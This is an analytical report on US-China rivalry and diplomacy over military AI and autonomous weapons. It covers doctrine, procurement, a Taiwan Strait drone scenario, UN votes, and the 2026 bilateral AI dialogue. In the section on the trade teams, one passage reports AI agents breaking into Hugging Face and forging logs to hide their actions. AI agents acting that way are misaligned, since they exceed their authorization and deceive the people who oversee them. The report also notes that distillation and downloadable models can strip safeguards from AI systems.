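Chinese military writers divide modern war into stages. Mechanised war depended on engines and armour, and "informatized" war on sensors and networks. In "intelligentized" war, AI helps interpret what the sensors detect, choose a response and control the weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon", and in October 2022 Xi told the Communist Party's congress to speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

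The theory is mainly about the speed of decisions. An army that understands a battle and acts before its opponent can react may win with weaker weapons. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) describes Chinese officers who expected that combat would eventually become too fast for human minds to follow. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions for the same reason. Hegseth's "speed wins" is close to this doctrine.

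China also wants military AI because it doubts its own officers. It has not fought a major war since 1979, and its military press has complained for years of the "five incapables", commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand orders from above, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Software that recommends a plan is therefore attractive, but it is also risky because officers who cannot judge a situation would be unable to tell whether the plan is sound.

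### What China has bought and shown

Purchase records give the best public view of Chinese demand for military AI. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University, covers more than 2,800 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups won the most work, but many suppliers were young private companies and universities with no obvious military history. This supports the American argument that a buyer's civilian status is a poor guide to who will end up using a chip.

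Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen procurement notices from Chinese military bodies that year mentioned DeepSeek, while only one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Norinco, a state arms maker, had shown a vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to carry out support missions on its own at 50 kilometres per hour. Researchers in Xi'an said their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield situations in 48 seconds, a job they thought would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not establish which of the products in the records it reviewed had been built. The notices show only what military units wanted, and the researchers' figure measures the speed of their system but not the quality of its assessments.

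China has the stronger industrial base for drones. Hicks and Sherman write that DJI, a Chinese company, had captured almost all of the commercial market for small drones and many of their parts, so the Pentagon had to work around a supply chain that China dominated. The table separates what each side uses from what it has only shown or announced.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| In use | Switchblade 600 munitions; commercial chatbots on GenAI.mil | Reconnaissance drones that fly regularly around Taiwan under remote control |
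| Shown or in development | Software to command mixed groups of drones | The GJ-11 stealth drone, filmed flying with crewed fighters; Jiu Tian, a large drone designed to release smaller ones, which first flew in December 2025; a swarm of about 200 drones under one soldier, shown on state television in January 2026 |
| Requested, announced or claimed | $54 billion for autonomous warfare; the new command | DeepSeek planning tools; Norinco's self-driving vehicle |

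The GJ-11 may already be in service in small numbers. A televised demonstration of a drone swarm, by contrast, provides little evidence of how the drones would perform against an enemy that was jamming and shooting at them.

In its December 2025 annual report to Congress on Chinese military power, the Pentagon wrote that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. It also judged that Chinese language models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Both are American assessments, and the first does not imply that China has decided to start a war.

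### A case in the Taiwan Strait

Liao told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. The Taiwan Strait is the obvious setting for one. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, told The Washington Post that he wanted to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded Taiwan, to gain a month for other forces to arrive.

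The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so a landing ship moving at 33 kilometres per hour can cross it in about four hours. An American warship coming from Guam at full speed would need about two days, so weapons meant to stop the first wave must already be nearby. Chinese missiles could hit the headquarters that control those weapons within minutes.

Suppose, then, that an operator on Taiwan's coast is steering an attack drone toward a Chinese landing ship 60 kilometres away. As the drone closes in, a jammer on an escort ship 6 kilometres from it starts transmitting on the same frequency. Radio power falls with the square of distance. If *P* is a transmitter's power and *d* its distance from the drone, and the antennas are alike, the drone receives the two signals in this ratio:

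jammer ÷ operator = (*P*ⱼ ÷ *P*ₒ) × (*d*ₒ ÷ *d*ⱼ)²

If both transmit at equal power, the jammer's signal is (60 ÷ 6)², or 100, times as strong as the operator's. Directional antennas and rapid frequency changes can partly offset this, but the jammer's advantage grows with every kilometre the drone flies toward the ship.

Designers must decide in advance what the drone does if its link fails. It can turn back, in which case jamming is a complete defence. It can fly on to the ship's last known position, but the last 6 kilometres take 3.6 minutes at 100 kilometres per hour, and the ship will have moved 2 kilometres by then. It can keep its camera on the ship the operator chose, which works until smoke or cloud blocks its view. Or it can search for any ship that looks like a Chinese warship and attack it, which makes the drone an autonomous weapon. A commander who expects heavy jamming will at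 least want the last option to be available.

The strait is also one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. If the area held 50 warships and 200 civilian vessels, and the software recognised 90% of the warships but mistook 5% of the civilian vessels for warships, it would mark 45 warships and 10 civilian vessels as targets. Nearly one target in five would be wrong. Real ships would be harder to classify because China has practised carrying troops on civilian ferries, so a ferry that is a lawful target could look the same as one full of passengers.

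China has its own reasons to remove human operators. If 1,000 drones attacked a fleet over half an hour, one would arrive every 1.8 seconds, too fast for a person to approve each defensive shot. Chinese planners must also expect American jamming and strikes on their command posts, and they would want drones that could keep working if either succeeded.

Each side can describe its programmes as defensive. Washington sees a stockpile of American drones near Taiwan as deterrence, since it would be useful mainly against an invasion, while Beijing sees it as help for a government that China wants to bring under its control. According to Hicks and Sherman, Chinese state television marked Replicator's first anniversary in 2024 with a half-hour programme calling the initiative a "conspiracy", which they took as a sign that the plan had unsettled Beijing. Washington sees Chinese swarms that could survive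 American jamming as preparation for a landing. In the second of the two games described earlier, purchases like these make each government think the other is less likely to hold back.

The most dangerous moment might come before any invasion, if a patrol drone loses its link during a tense blockade exercise, misidentifies a coast guard cutter and sinks it. The drone's owner would say it was an accident, but players in the Thailand group's exercise expected a rival to disbelieve this unless the owner had already shown how it tests its weapons. The other government would have minutes or hours to decide whether this was the first shot of a war. The two governments could make such an accident less likely by promising each other that their armed drones on peacetime patrol will turn back when they lose contact. Neither could verify the other's promise, but both would give up little, since they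 could still change the setting in wartime.

### Doubts inside both armed forces

Chinese specialists are less confident in their military's AI than the parades suggest. Sam Bresnick, one of the Georgetown researchers, read dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The writers worried that China's forces lacked good combat data, that enemies could jam or hack the networks that AI depends on, and that commanders would not trust systems whose reasoning they couldn't follow. Many thought the United States was ahead. Some of the writers may have exaggerated to win bigger budgets, but the problems they describe are real, and American engineers struggle with them too.

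They also disagree about command. In 2025 PLA Daily, the army's newspaper, argued that AI should assist human commanders, not replace them. The Communist Party has a strong political reason to agree, because it insists on controlling the army, and a weapon that picks its own targets is hard to control from Beijing. But if commanders kept that control in a war with heavy jamming, many of their drones would turn back.

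American testers have similar worries but less power to act on them than they had in 2023. In 2025, Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office by about half. The reorganisation also removed deputy directors whose rank had given them weight in arguments with the services, according to *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, a Defense News report on findings by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver technology quickly and within budget. It recommended that programmes start with technology that already works, which would have ruled out the Replicator systems that existed only as a concept.

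## Votes and declarations on autonomous weapons, 2023 to 2026

The two governments have never negotiated with each other on any detailed rule for autonomous weapons, such as a promise about patrol drones. Their positions are easier to compare in larger forums, where both have had to respond to the same texts. The table lists the main occasions, with votes shown as for, against and abstaining. None of these texts is legally binding.

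| Date | Text | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | "Call to Action", The Hague summit | More than 50 states | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| 1 November 2023 | Autonomous weapons, UN committee | 164–5–8 | For | Abstained |
| September 2024 | "Blueprint for Action", Seoul summit | More than 60 states | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| 2 December 2024 | Autonomous weapons, UN General Assembly | 166–3–15 | For | Abstained |
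| 1 December 2025 | Autonomous weapons, UN General Assembly | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained |
| 1 December 2025 | Military AI, UN General Assembly | 167–5–5 | Against | Almost certainly for |
| February 2026 | "Pathways to Action", A Coruña summit | 45 states | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| 29 October 2026 | Autonomous weapons, UN committee | 163–5–9 | Against | Abstained |
| 21 November 2026 | Two more years of work on autonomous weapons, Geneva | Consensus | Did not block | Did not block |

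### Three summits on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which companies and scholars attend alongside governments. The United States and China both endorsed the text from the first summit, in The Hague, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). The United States also endorsed the text from the Seoul summit the next year, but China did not.

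The Seoul text included a line on human control of nuclear weapons, similar to the one Xi accepted in Lima two months later. China may have refused it in front of sixty other governments because of the reluctance to disagree publicly with Russia that Sullivan described.

The two countries split in the same way over the State Department's Political Declaration on military AI. By late 2024, nearly 60 states had endorsed it, most of them American allies and partners, but China had not.

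Neither the United States nor China signed the joint declaration at the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed on the last day, Waldersee reported for Reuters in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Later signatures brought the total to 45, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Ukraine, according to the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

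Several delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies than before, even if these were not legally binding. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared the governments' position to a prisoner's dilemma.

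The dilemma is real, but the text would have constrained very few states. REAIM's *Pathways to Action* calls for human involvement that is "appropriate" to the situation and the task, which is close to the Pentagon's own phrase. It also calls on states to review AI-enabled weapons for legality, train their operators and test each system for defined uses. The United States had asked other countries to do all three in its Political Declaration.

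The United States may have been less receptive to the request for testing because Hegseth's strategy, issued four weeks earlier, had treated testing as a possible obstacle to speed. China may have disliked the request to share information about national policies and oversight, although each state could withhold whatever it considered a security matter. Both explanations are guesses based on the two governments' other behaviour.

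The summit also asked states to consider crisis-communication arrangements to reduce the risk of unintended escalation. Seven months later, the United States and China agreed on a direct line for AI incidents, so neither can have objected strongly to the idea.

### Civilian AI at the United Nations

The two governments found it much easier to cooperate on AI resolutions that left out military uses, as two did in 2024. On 21 March the General Assembly adopted by consensus its first resolution on AI, China News Service reported. The United States had drafted the text, which dealt with safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and China co-sponsored it. That July the Assembly adopted a Chinese text on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity, with the United States as a co-sponsor.

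That consensus has since broken down. On 25 November 2026 a UN committee approved another draft on civilian AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI, a role Beijing has wanted it to have since the Geneva talks. The European Union objected along with the United States, so the split over who should write the rules is no longer just between Washington and Beijing.

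### The American vote changes

In 2023, Austria and 42 co-sponsors brought the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons to its disarmament committee. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* reports that the United States voted for the resolution and China abstained. Ten days later, the South China Morning Post predicted a pledge on autonomous weapons. Such a pledge would have been a remarkable change for China, which had just declined to support a resolution that did not ban anything.

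Human Rights Watch (2024) pointed out that China and several other abstainers were investing heavily in military AI and autonomous weapons. But abstaining states do not all have the same motive. The roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) shows China abstaining alongside India, Israel, Poland, the three Baltic states and Ukraine, which was fighting a war where drones played a major role.

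In 2025 the United States changed its vote on the General Assembly's autonomous weapons resolution from yes to no. The resolution also asked for more that year. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the Assembly called on members of the CCW, the convention on conventional weapons, to finish drafting the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". A government that opposes a treaty could have voted no for that reason alone.

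However, the United States also voted against the resolution on military AI that day, and the wording does less to explain that vote. The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two summits, had sponsored the resolution. It urged states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI and arranged a three-day exchange of views in Geneva. Klare notes that the Biden administration had supported a similar text in 2024. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* connects the new American voting pattern to Trump's re-election. The evidence favours that explanation, since the United States opposed even an exchange of views.

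China almost certainly voted for the military AI resolution, because the United Nations does not list it among the five states that opposed it or the five that abstained. So by the end of 2025, China supported UN discussion of military AI in general but did not support resolutions on autonomous weapons, while the United States was voting against both kinds of resolution.

In October 2026 the committee called for negotiations on an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus were opposed, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. China again abstained. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of Ifri, a French research institute, told the newspaper that China was being deliberately ambiguous. China says it favours a legally binding instrument once conditions are ripe, without committing to a date.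 Abstaining does Beijing less diplomatic harm than voting against the 163 states in favour, many of them developing countries that it courts elsewhere in the UN.

### The expert group's draft

A majority can pass a General Assembly resolution over American objections, but the resolution cannot require governments to negotiate. They have therefore done most of the detailed work in Geneva, in a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention has 128 member states, including the United States, China and Russia, and any of them can block a decision.

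The group's task was to draft the elements of an instrument by the end of 2026, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty concluded by then. In 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the experts agreed on a text on 5 September 2026. The text defines lethal autonomous weapons, but the experts left open whether any instrument based on it would be legally binding. Head Topics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter* reports that, according to Germany's foreign ministry, the group also agreed on a two-tier approach in which states would ban weapons that operate entirely outside human control and regulate other weapons with autonomous functions.

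China had suggested a similar two-tier structure in 2022, but with more conditions for a ban. In the German description, a weapon belongs in the first tier if it operates completely outside human control, which is only one of China's five conditions. Two governments could therefore support a two-tier treaty while disagreeing about nearly every weapon it might ban.

Campaigners also found large gaps in the September text. Head Topics reports that the text lacks central safeguards on traceability, predictability and reliability. Like the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, it also leaves out AI that selects targets for people to approve, such as the software Israel's army used in Gaza.

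### The November review conference

CCW members met for five days in November 2026 to decide what to do with the draft. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that members start negotiating rules, according to WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In early October the United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument. The ICRC and campaign groups wanted to finish within one year.

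The delegates agreed to spend two years "elaborating" an instrument. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegates had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains that the expert group can recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol. Governments will have to agree to that by consensus as well.

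Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" because a binding treaty remains possible. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity. Both have a point. The United States had asked for five years but accepted two, and the delegates agreed to work on an instrument after failing to do so in more than a decade of discussion. But the countries that oppose binding rules can still block them in 2028.

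Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States more than China for the weak result. Russia had also used the consensus rule to prevent the regular review of the convention's existing protocols. Under that rule, a government content to wait doesn't need to object if others already do, so China's support for an eventual treaty has not yet been tested. If Washington and Moscow dropped their opposition, Beijing would have to say whether conditions were ripe.

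Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, without the countries that object. Governments did this with anti-personnel landmines in 1997, and the United States, China and Russia never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might still discourage its members from buying them and make their use less acceptable. But it would not directly limit the drones that the American and Chinese armed forces are preparing for a war over Taiwan.

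### How each approach would treat the Harpy

The United States holds that the existing law of war covers autonomous weapons and that each government can review its own weapons. Other governments broadly agree that this law applies but disagree on whether to add specific prohibitions and limits, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

Israel's Harpy, a radar-hunting drone that China bought in the 1990s, is a useful test of both countries' positions because it is real and plainly autonomous. China's ban would not cover it, since it attacks only radars and does not learn in use. Under the American approach, a comparable weapon would be legal if it passed the Pentagon's reviews and commanders used it carefully.

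Suppose, though, that an enemy parks a radar truck beside a clinic. The Harpy detects the radar but not the clinic. A Pentagon review might establish that the weapon reliably finds radars, but the reviewers could not know where the enemy would park. The commander has to judge at launch whether radars in the search area are likely to be near civilians. That judgment is reasonable if the drone will spend an hour searching a valley that scouts have just looked at, but it is much closer to a guess if the drone will search a whole province for most of a day.

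The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict or control, ban those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. The ban on targeting people would not apply to the Harpy, because it targets radars, even though people operate them. The ban on unpredictable weapons might apply if the search area were large enough. The ICRC would probably allow the Harpy if its use were tightly limited in time and place.

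The three approaches differ more when the target is a person, as it would be if a manufacturer replaced the radar sensor with a camera and software that recognised soldiers by their uniforms and rifles.

| Approach | The Harpy | The imagined version that hunts soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| China's proposed ban | Not banned | Not banned if it attacks only soldiers and does not learn in use |
| American reliance on existing law and national review | Allowed if it passes review and commanders use it carefully | Allowed on the same terms, though it might fail the legal review |
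| The ICRC's proposed treaty | Probably allowed within limits on time and place | Banned |

The drone that targets soldiers might fail an American legal review, because the law protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and software that can identify a uniform may not recognise a surrender. But American officials would conduct the review, and they could decide that the drone was accurate enough. The ICRC's proposed treaty would not let any government make that decision for itself.

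Supporters of the treaty also want a firm rule because these weapons are fairly cheap to make, so they could spread quickly. The UN human rights office warns that armed groups and criminals could get the ones that target people. Another reason is that it may be hard to hold anyone responsible when a machine attacks the wrong person.

The best objection to relying on a treaty for protection is that compliance would be as hard to check as it is for nuclear command software. A government that kept its promise might find in the first week of a war that its enemy had not. This objection is serious, but it applies just as much to the national reviews that Washington prefers.

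The American and Chinese approaches to both versions of the drone are closer to each other than to the ICRC's. The United States could probably accept China's ban without giving up any weapon it is known to have. It mainly objects to binding international rules.

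## April to September 2026, how official talks resumed

The two governments returned to official talks because of a commercial AI model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software, not because of the arguments about weapons.

### What Claude Mythos changed

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release it to the public. Instead, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to help selected organisations protect their systems against the kind of attack Mythos had made possible. By July the project had 150 members in 15 countries. MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point for the talks.

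An attacker who knows of an unrepaired flaw in a program can break into computers that run it, and banks and hospitals in both countries run much of the same software. Singer wrote in May that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had uncovered flaws experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon have similar abilities. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had warned that someone could use AI to attack American banks on a large scale.

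Both governments worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, according to SCMP's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Beijing could accept this risk more easily than that of runaway AI, which its officials had treated as theoretical in Geneva, because nobody has to believe in AGI to see what a gang could do with a copy of Mythos.

But Mythos also gave each government a new reason to fear the other. Chinese companies let anyone download almost all of their models. If one of them released a model as capable as Mythos, it could never recall it, and criminals could remove the safeguards. Beijing had to consider that Americans could use Mythos to search Chinese systems for flaws, while no Chinese organisation was allowed to use it.

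Anthropic included no Chinese institutions in Glasswing, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. A hypothetical case shows how exclusion could do harm. Mythos finds a flaw in a database program that hospitals use everywhere, and Glasswing members protect themselves within days. The program's maker releases a fix on day 30, and by day 32 attackers have worked out the flaw by comparing the old and new versions. A Shanghai hospital that takes two weeks to install updates is exposed for 12 days, until day 44. An American hospital outside Glasswing would be no better off, but software written in China for Chinese users might never be checked by Mythos.

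Anthropic had a good reason to refuse, because a tool that finds flaws for repair can also be used to exploit them, and the company could not have checked what a Chinese user did with it. Still, Chinese researchers argue that they can't properly assess a model's safety without access to it, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, and people in Washington can easily interpret this as pressure to hand over sensitive technology. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, called Chinese access to the latest American models "politically radioactive", even for defensive use.

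### The Beijing summit

Trump was due in Beijing in mid-May. On 6 May The Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering an official AI dialogue, with Bessent leading for the United States. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) lists the three risks the newspaper said were under consideration: frontier models that fail unexpectedly or escape control, autonomous weapons that behave in uncontrolled ways, and large attacks by terrorists or criminals using models that anyone can download.

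After the summit, officials talked mostly about the last of these. Bessent told CNBC that "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking." He said they would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting the models, but he did not mention weapons.

Trump was less sure. He told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, but that it was "a little hard" to put them on "when we are competing with each other", according to the transcript that Geopolitechs published. Moments later he said "we want to have some guardrails". His doubt matches the first of the two games described earlier, in which a country that holds back loses no matter what its rival does. That is a fair worry about limits on how capable models may become, but it applies much less to Bessent's protocol, because the United States does not fall behind China by keeping a model away from a criminal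 gang.

On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed that the presidents had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had made no formal announcement, which Asia Society took as an early sign that Washington's institutions were less ready for the dialogue than Beijing's. A simpler explanation is that an administration promising to win the AI race had little reason to publicize talks with China.

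In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology. That is about right for the formal results. But the two governments had not agreed to hold official talks on AI since 2024, and this time the Americans publicly supported them.

Bessent's aim would burden China more than the United States, because American companies keep their strongest models on their own computers while Chinese companies publish theirs. Taken literally, a promise to keep powerful models from non-state actors would require China to stop publishing them, which is its main way of spreading its technology. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see such pressure as a disguised attempt to hold back its industry. They also point out that the United States doesn't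 restrict its own downloadable models, and that the 2025 AI Action Plan encourages them.

The Americans probably changed their minds that spring because of Mythos. Bessent mentioned the model's sudden jump in ability when he explained the planned talks. Mythos explains China's position less well, since Xi had suggested in Busan, five months before the announcement, that the two countries work together on AI. Fudan University's scholars note that Trump's trip to Beijing for the summit had been delayed several times because of events elsewhere in the world, so the timing was partly luck. If Trump had gone in March, when only a small circle knew about Mythos, AI might well have got no more attention than it did in Busan.

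### The June order

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about hacking and biology. Three days later the US government sent the company an export control order restricting foreign access to both models. According to Asia Society, officials feared that foreign adversaries and non-state actors could get around Fable's safeguards.

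The order applied to foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries. Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable from everyone. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

Until then, only a private company's decision had kept Mythos from a Chinese think tank that wanted it, but now the US government was blocking access too. The order was meant to keep dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands, but it also showed that Washington could cut off a model as abruptly as it had cut off the H20 chip the year before. Asia Society suggests that this may have led companies and governments elsewhere to look at Chinese models, which nobody can take back once they are downloaded.

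### The copying accusations

That same month Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of stealing from Fable to build its K3 model. He said Moonshot had used distillation (Chen, 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*).

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. A developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions, collects the answers, and adjusts its own model until it produces similar ones. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but making it costs far less than developing the same skills from scratch. The developer can work without the original's weights and with far fewer chips, so export controls on chips do little to stop distillation.

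Like Kratsios, American security agencies and the largest AI companies said Chinese firms were systematically distilling American models, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Beijing called the claims groundless and promised to retaliate if Washington targeted Chinese AI companies.

Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right. American companies can see who sends them suspicious numbers of questions, so they have evidence the public lacks, but they also gain if Washington punishes their competitors. Fable had been on the market only since 9 June, and Anthropic withdrew it for part of that time, so Moonshot would have had to work quickly.

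Distillation is also a safety problem of a kind, because a company that copies a model's coding skill acquires much of what hacking requires without having to copy the model's safeguards. But the American complaint was mainly about theft and lost advantage. Washington brought this commercial grievance to the 2026 talks, much as China had used the Geneva talks on AI risk to complain about American export controls.

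### From the diplomats to the trade teams

Diplomats and national security staff had handled the Geneva meeting. By May 2026, the teams negotiating tariffs were also coordinating on AI, according to Reuters reporting cited by Fudan University scholars. Bessent led the American side, and his counterpart was He Lifeng, a vice premier who oversees finance and trade with the United States.

The scholars thought the reason was practical, since these teams met often and reliably. The move also meant that the negotiators discussing AI had more authority to speak for their presidents than the officials in Geneva had. The scholars also saw a drawback, predicting that trade negotiators would steer the AI dialogue toward export controls. However, Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said publicly in September that American export controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI.

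The AI talks now depend on the trade truce. The truce of October 2025 was due to expire on 10 November 2026, when the two governments would already be arranging the next AI meeting. Bessent said they had extended it by two months, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. A new fight over tariffs could easily take up all the time of the few people in charge of both trade and AI.

Asia Times reported that news of a planned dialogue broke on 21 July. The date was still unclear in early September. Two people briefed on the planning told Chen to expect a meeting in the middle of the month, while a Treasury spokesperson said the two sides "may meet in October". Beijing had also not decided who would lead its side. One of Chen's sources thought it might be either He or Ding Xuexiang, the member of the party's top leadership who coordinates technology policy. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive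 who co-chairs an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI, privately sounded out the Chinese on American proposals.

One of those proposals would ask AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks. The timing was awkward because in July nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, an AI start-up, and forged logs to hide what they had done. The Americans also wanted to discuss how to monitor attacks directed by AI, and they worried about a future Chinese model as capable as Mythos.

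Chinese officials repeatedly told the Americans that the talks mattered to them, and saw them as a major result of the coming summit. They had shown little of this urgency in Geneva. In late August China's internet regulator publicly warned of "extreme AI loss of control risks", and a blog linked to state media insisted that any limits on frontier models apply equally to both countries. Singer told Chen that Chinese officials also worried about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough, whereas in 2024 the Americans had worried about China's safeguards.

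Chinese officials may have wanted a dialogue between the two "AI superpowers", as Bessent called them, because it confirms China's status and lets Beijing object to being shut out of American models. But those benefits were available in 2024 too. The change in what Chinese officials said about loss of control suggests that they had become more worried. Singer had found the same growing worry in the research. He noted that Shanghai AI Lab had tested models for extreme risks and got results that an Anthropic co-founder called similar to his own company's.

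### The New York talks and the Washington summit

Bessent's public statements that month were hard to reconcile. He had recently warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China won the AI race. On 16 September, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* that he was open to discussing shared risks with China. He could have meant both, but a Chinese negotiator might reasonably have asked which one guided American policy.

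He and Bessent met in New York on Sunday 20 September and spent the day discussing trade, investment and AI. That evening, Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. According to Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026), Bessent wanted the world's top two AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covered the AI talks in one sentence and did not mention the proposal.

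The next day, the United States had still not decided. Lawrence and Nitzberg (2026) reported in *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement* that the decision was up to the president.

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September and met Trump at the White House on the 24th. At the arrival ceremony he said that the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good" and should keep its development under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi's remarks at arrival ceremony at the White House* (2026). Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’* reported that he said in the talks that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other. That could be read as a mild complaint about export controls and the June order.

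Before the summit, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He was largely right about China, which also did not want to slow AI development. American technology executives and employees of leading AI companies had been calling for a slowdown, and China's foreign ministry had dismissed the idea of pacing AI as "fear-mongering".

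### Two texts on one agreement

The White House published its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September, and Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprinted its terms. China's Foreign Ministry published its own list the next day, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The State Council, China's cabinet, published the same wording on AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents alongside the American version.

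| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence"; the leaders "agreed to use the term" | AI; no agreement on a new term |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| What it is for | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same words, with "AI" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
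| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same words, with "AI" |

The wording is so close that the negotiators must have agreed on an English text, as they seem to have done in Lima. The small differences are therefore probably deliberate, or at least known to both sides.

Trump had recently begun saying "super intelligence", or SI, because he disliked the word "artificial". After the summit he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. China's foreign ministry replied that it respected "the US side's wording" but kept writing AI. This polite refusal contradicts the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to use the term.

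The difference matters little as long as SI means AI. But researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. A future official who read the American text in that sense could argue that an accident with an ordinary model was not an "SI incident", an argument the Chinese wording rules out.

The difference in dates has more practical effect. An October meeting would fit the American text but not the Chinese one. A mid-November meeting would clearly fit the Chinese text, and most people would probably accept that it fits the American one too. Earlier in the month, the Treasury had talked of October, which may be why the White House kept its wording looser. Both texts call the meeting the "next" exchange, so the governments apparently counted the September talks as the first.

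Either way, this was a firmer promise than the one China announced in August 2024, when it agreed to a second round "at an appropriate time" and no meeting followed. Outsiders could check by the end of November whether the two governments had kept it. But the governments promised only to meet and exchange views, and they set no date for the incident channel. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

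Neither text repeats the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons or mentions military AI. China's list says separately that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but the White House's terms, as Tulsa Today reprinted them, omit this. As at Woodside, the governments treated military contacts and AI as separate subjects.

### What should the talks be for?

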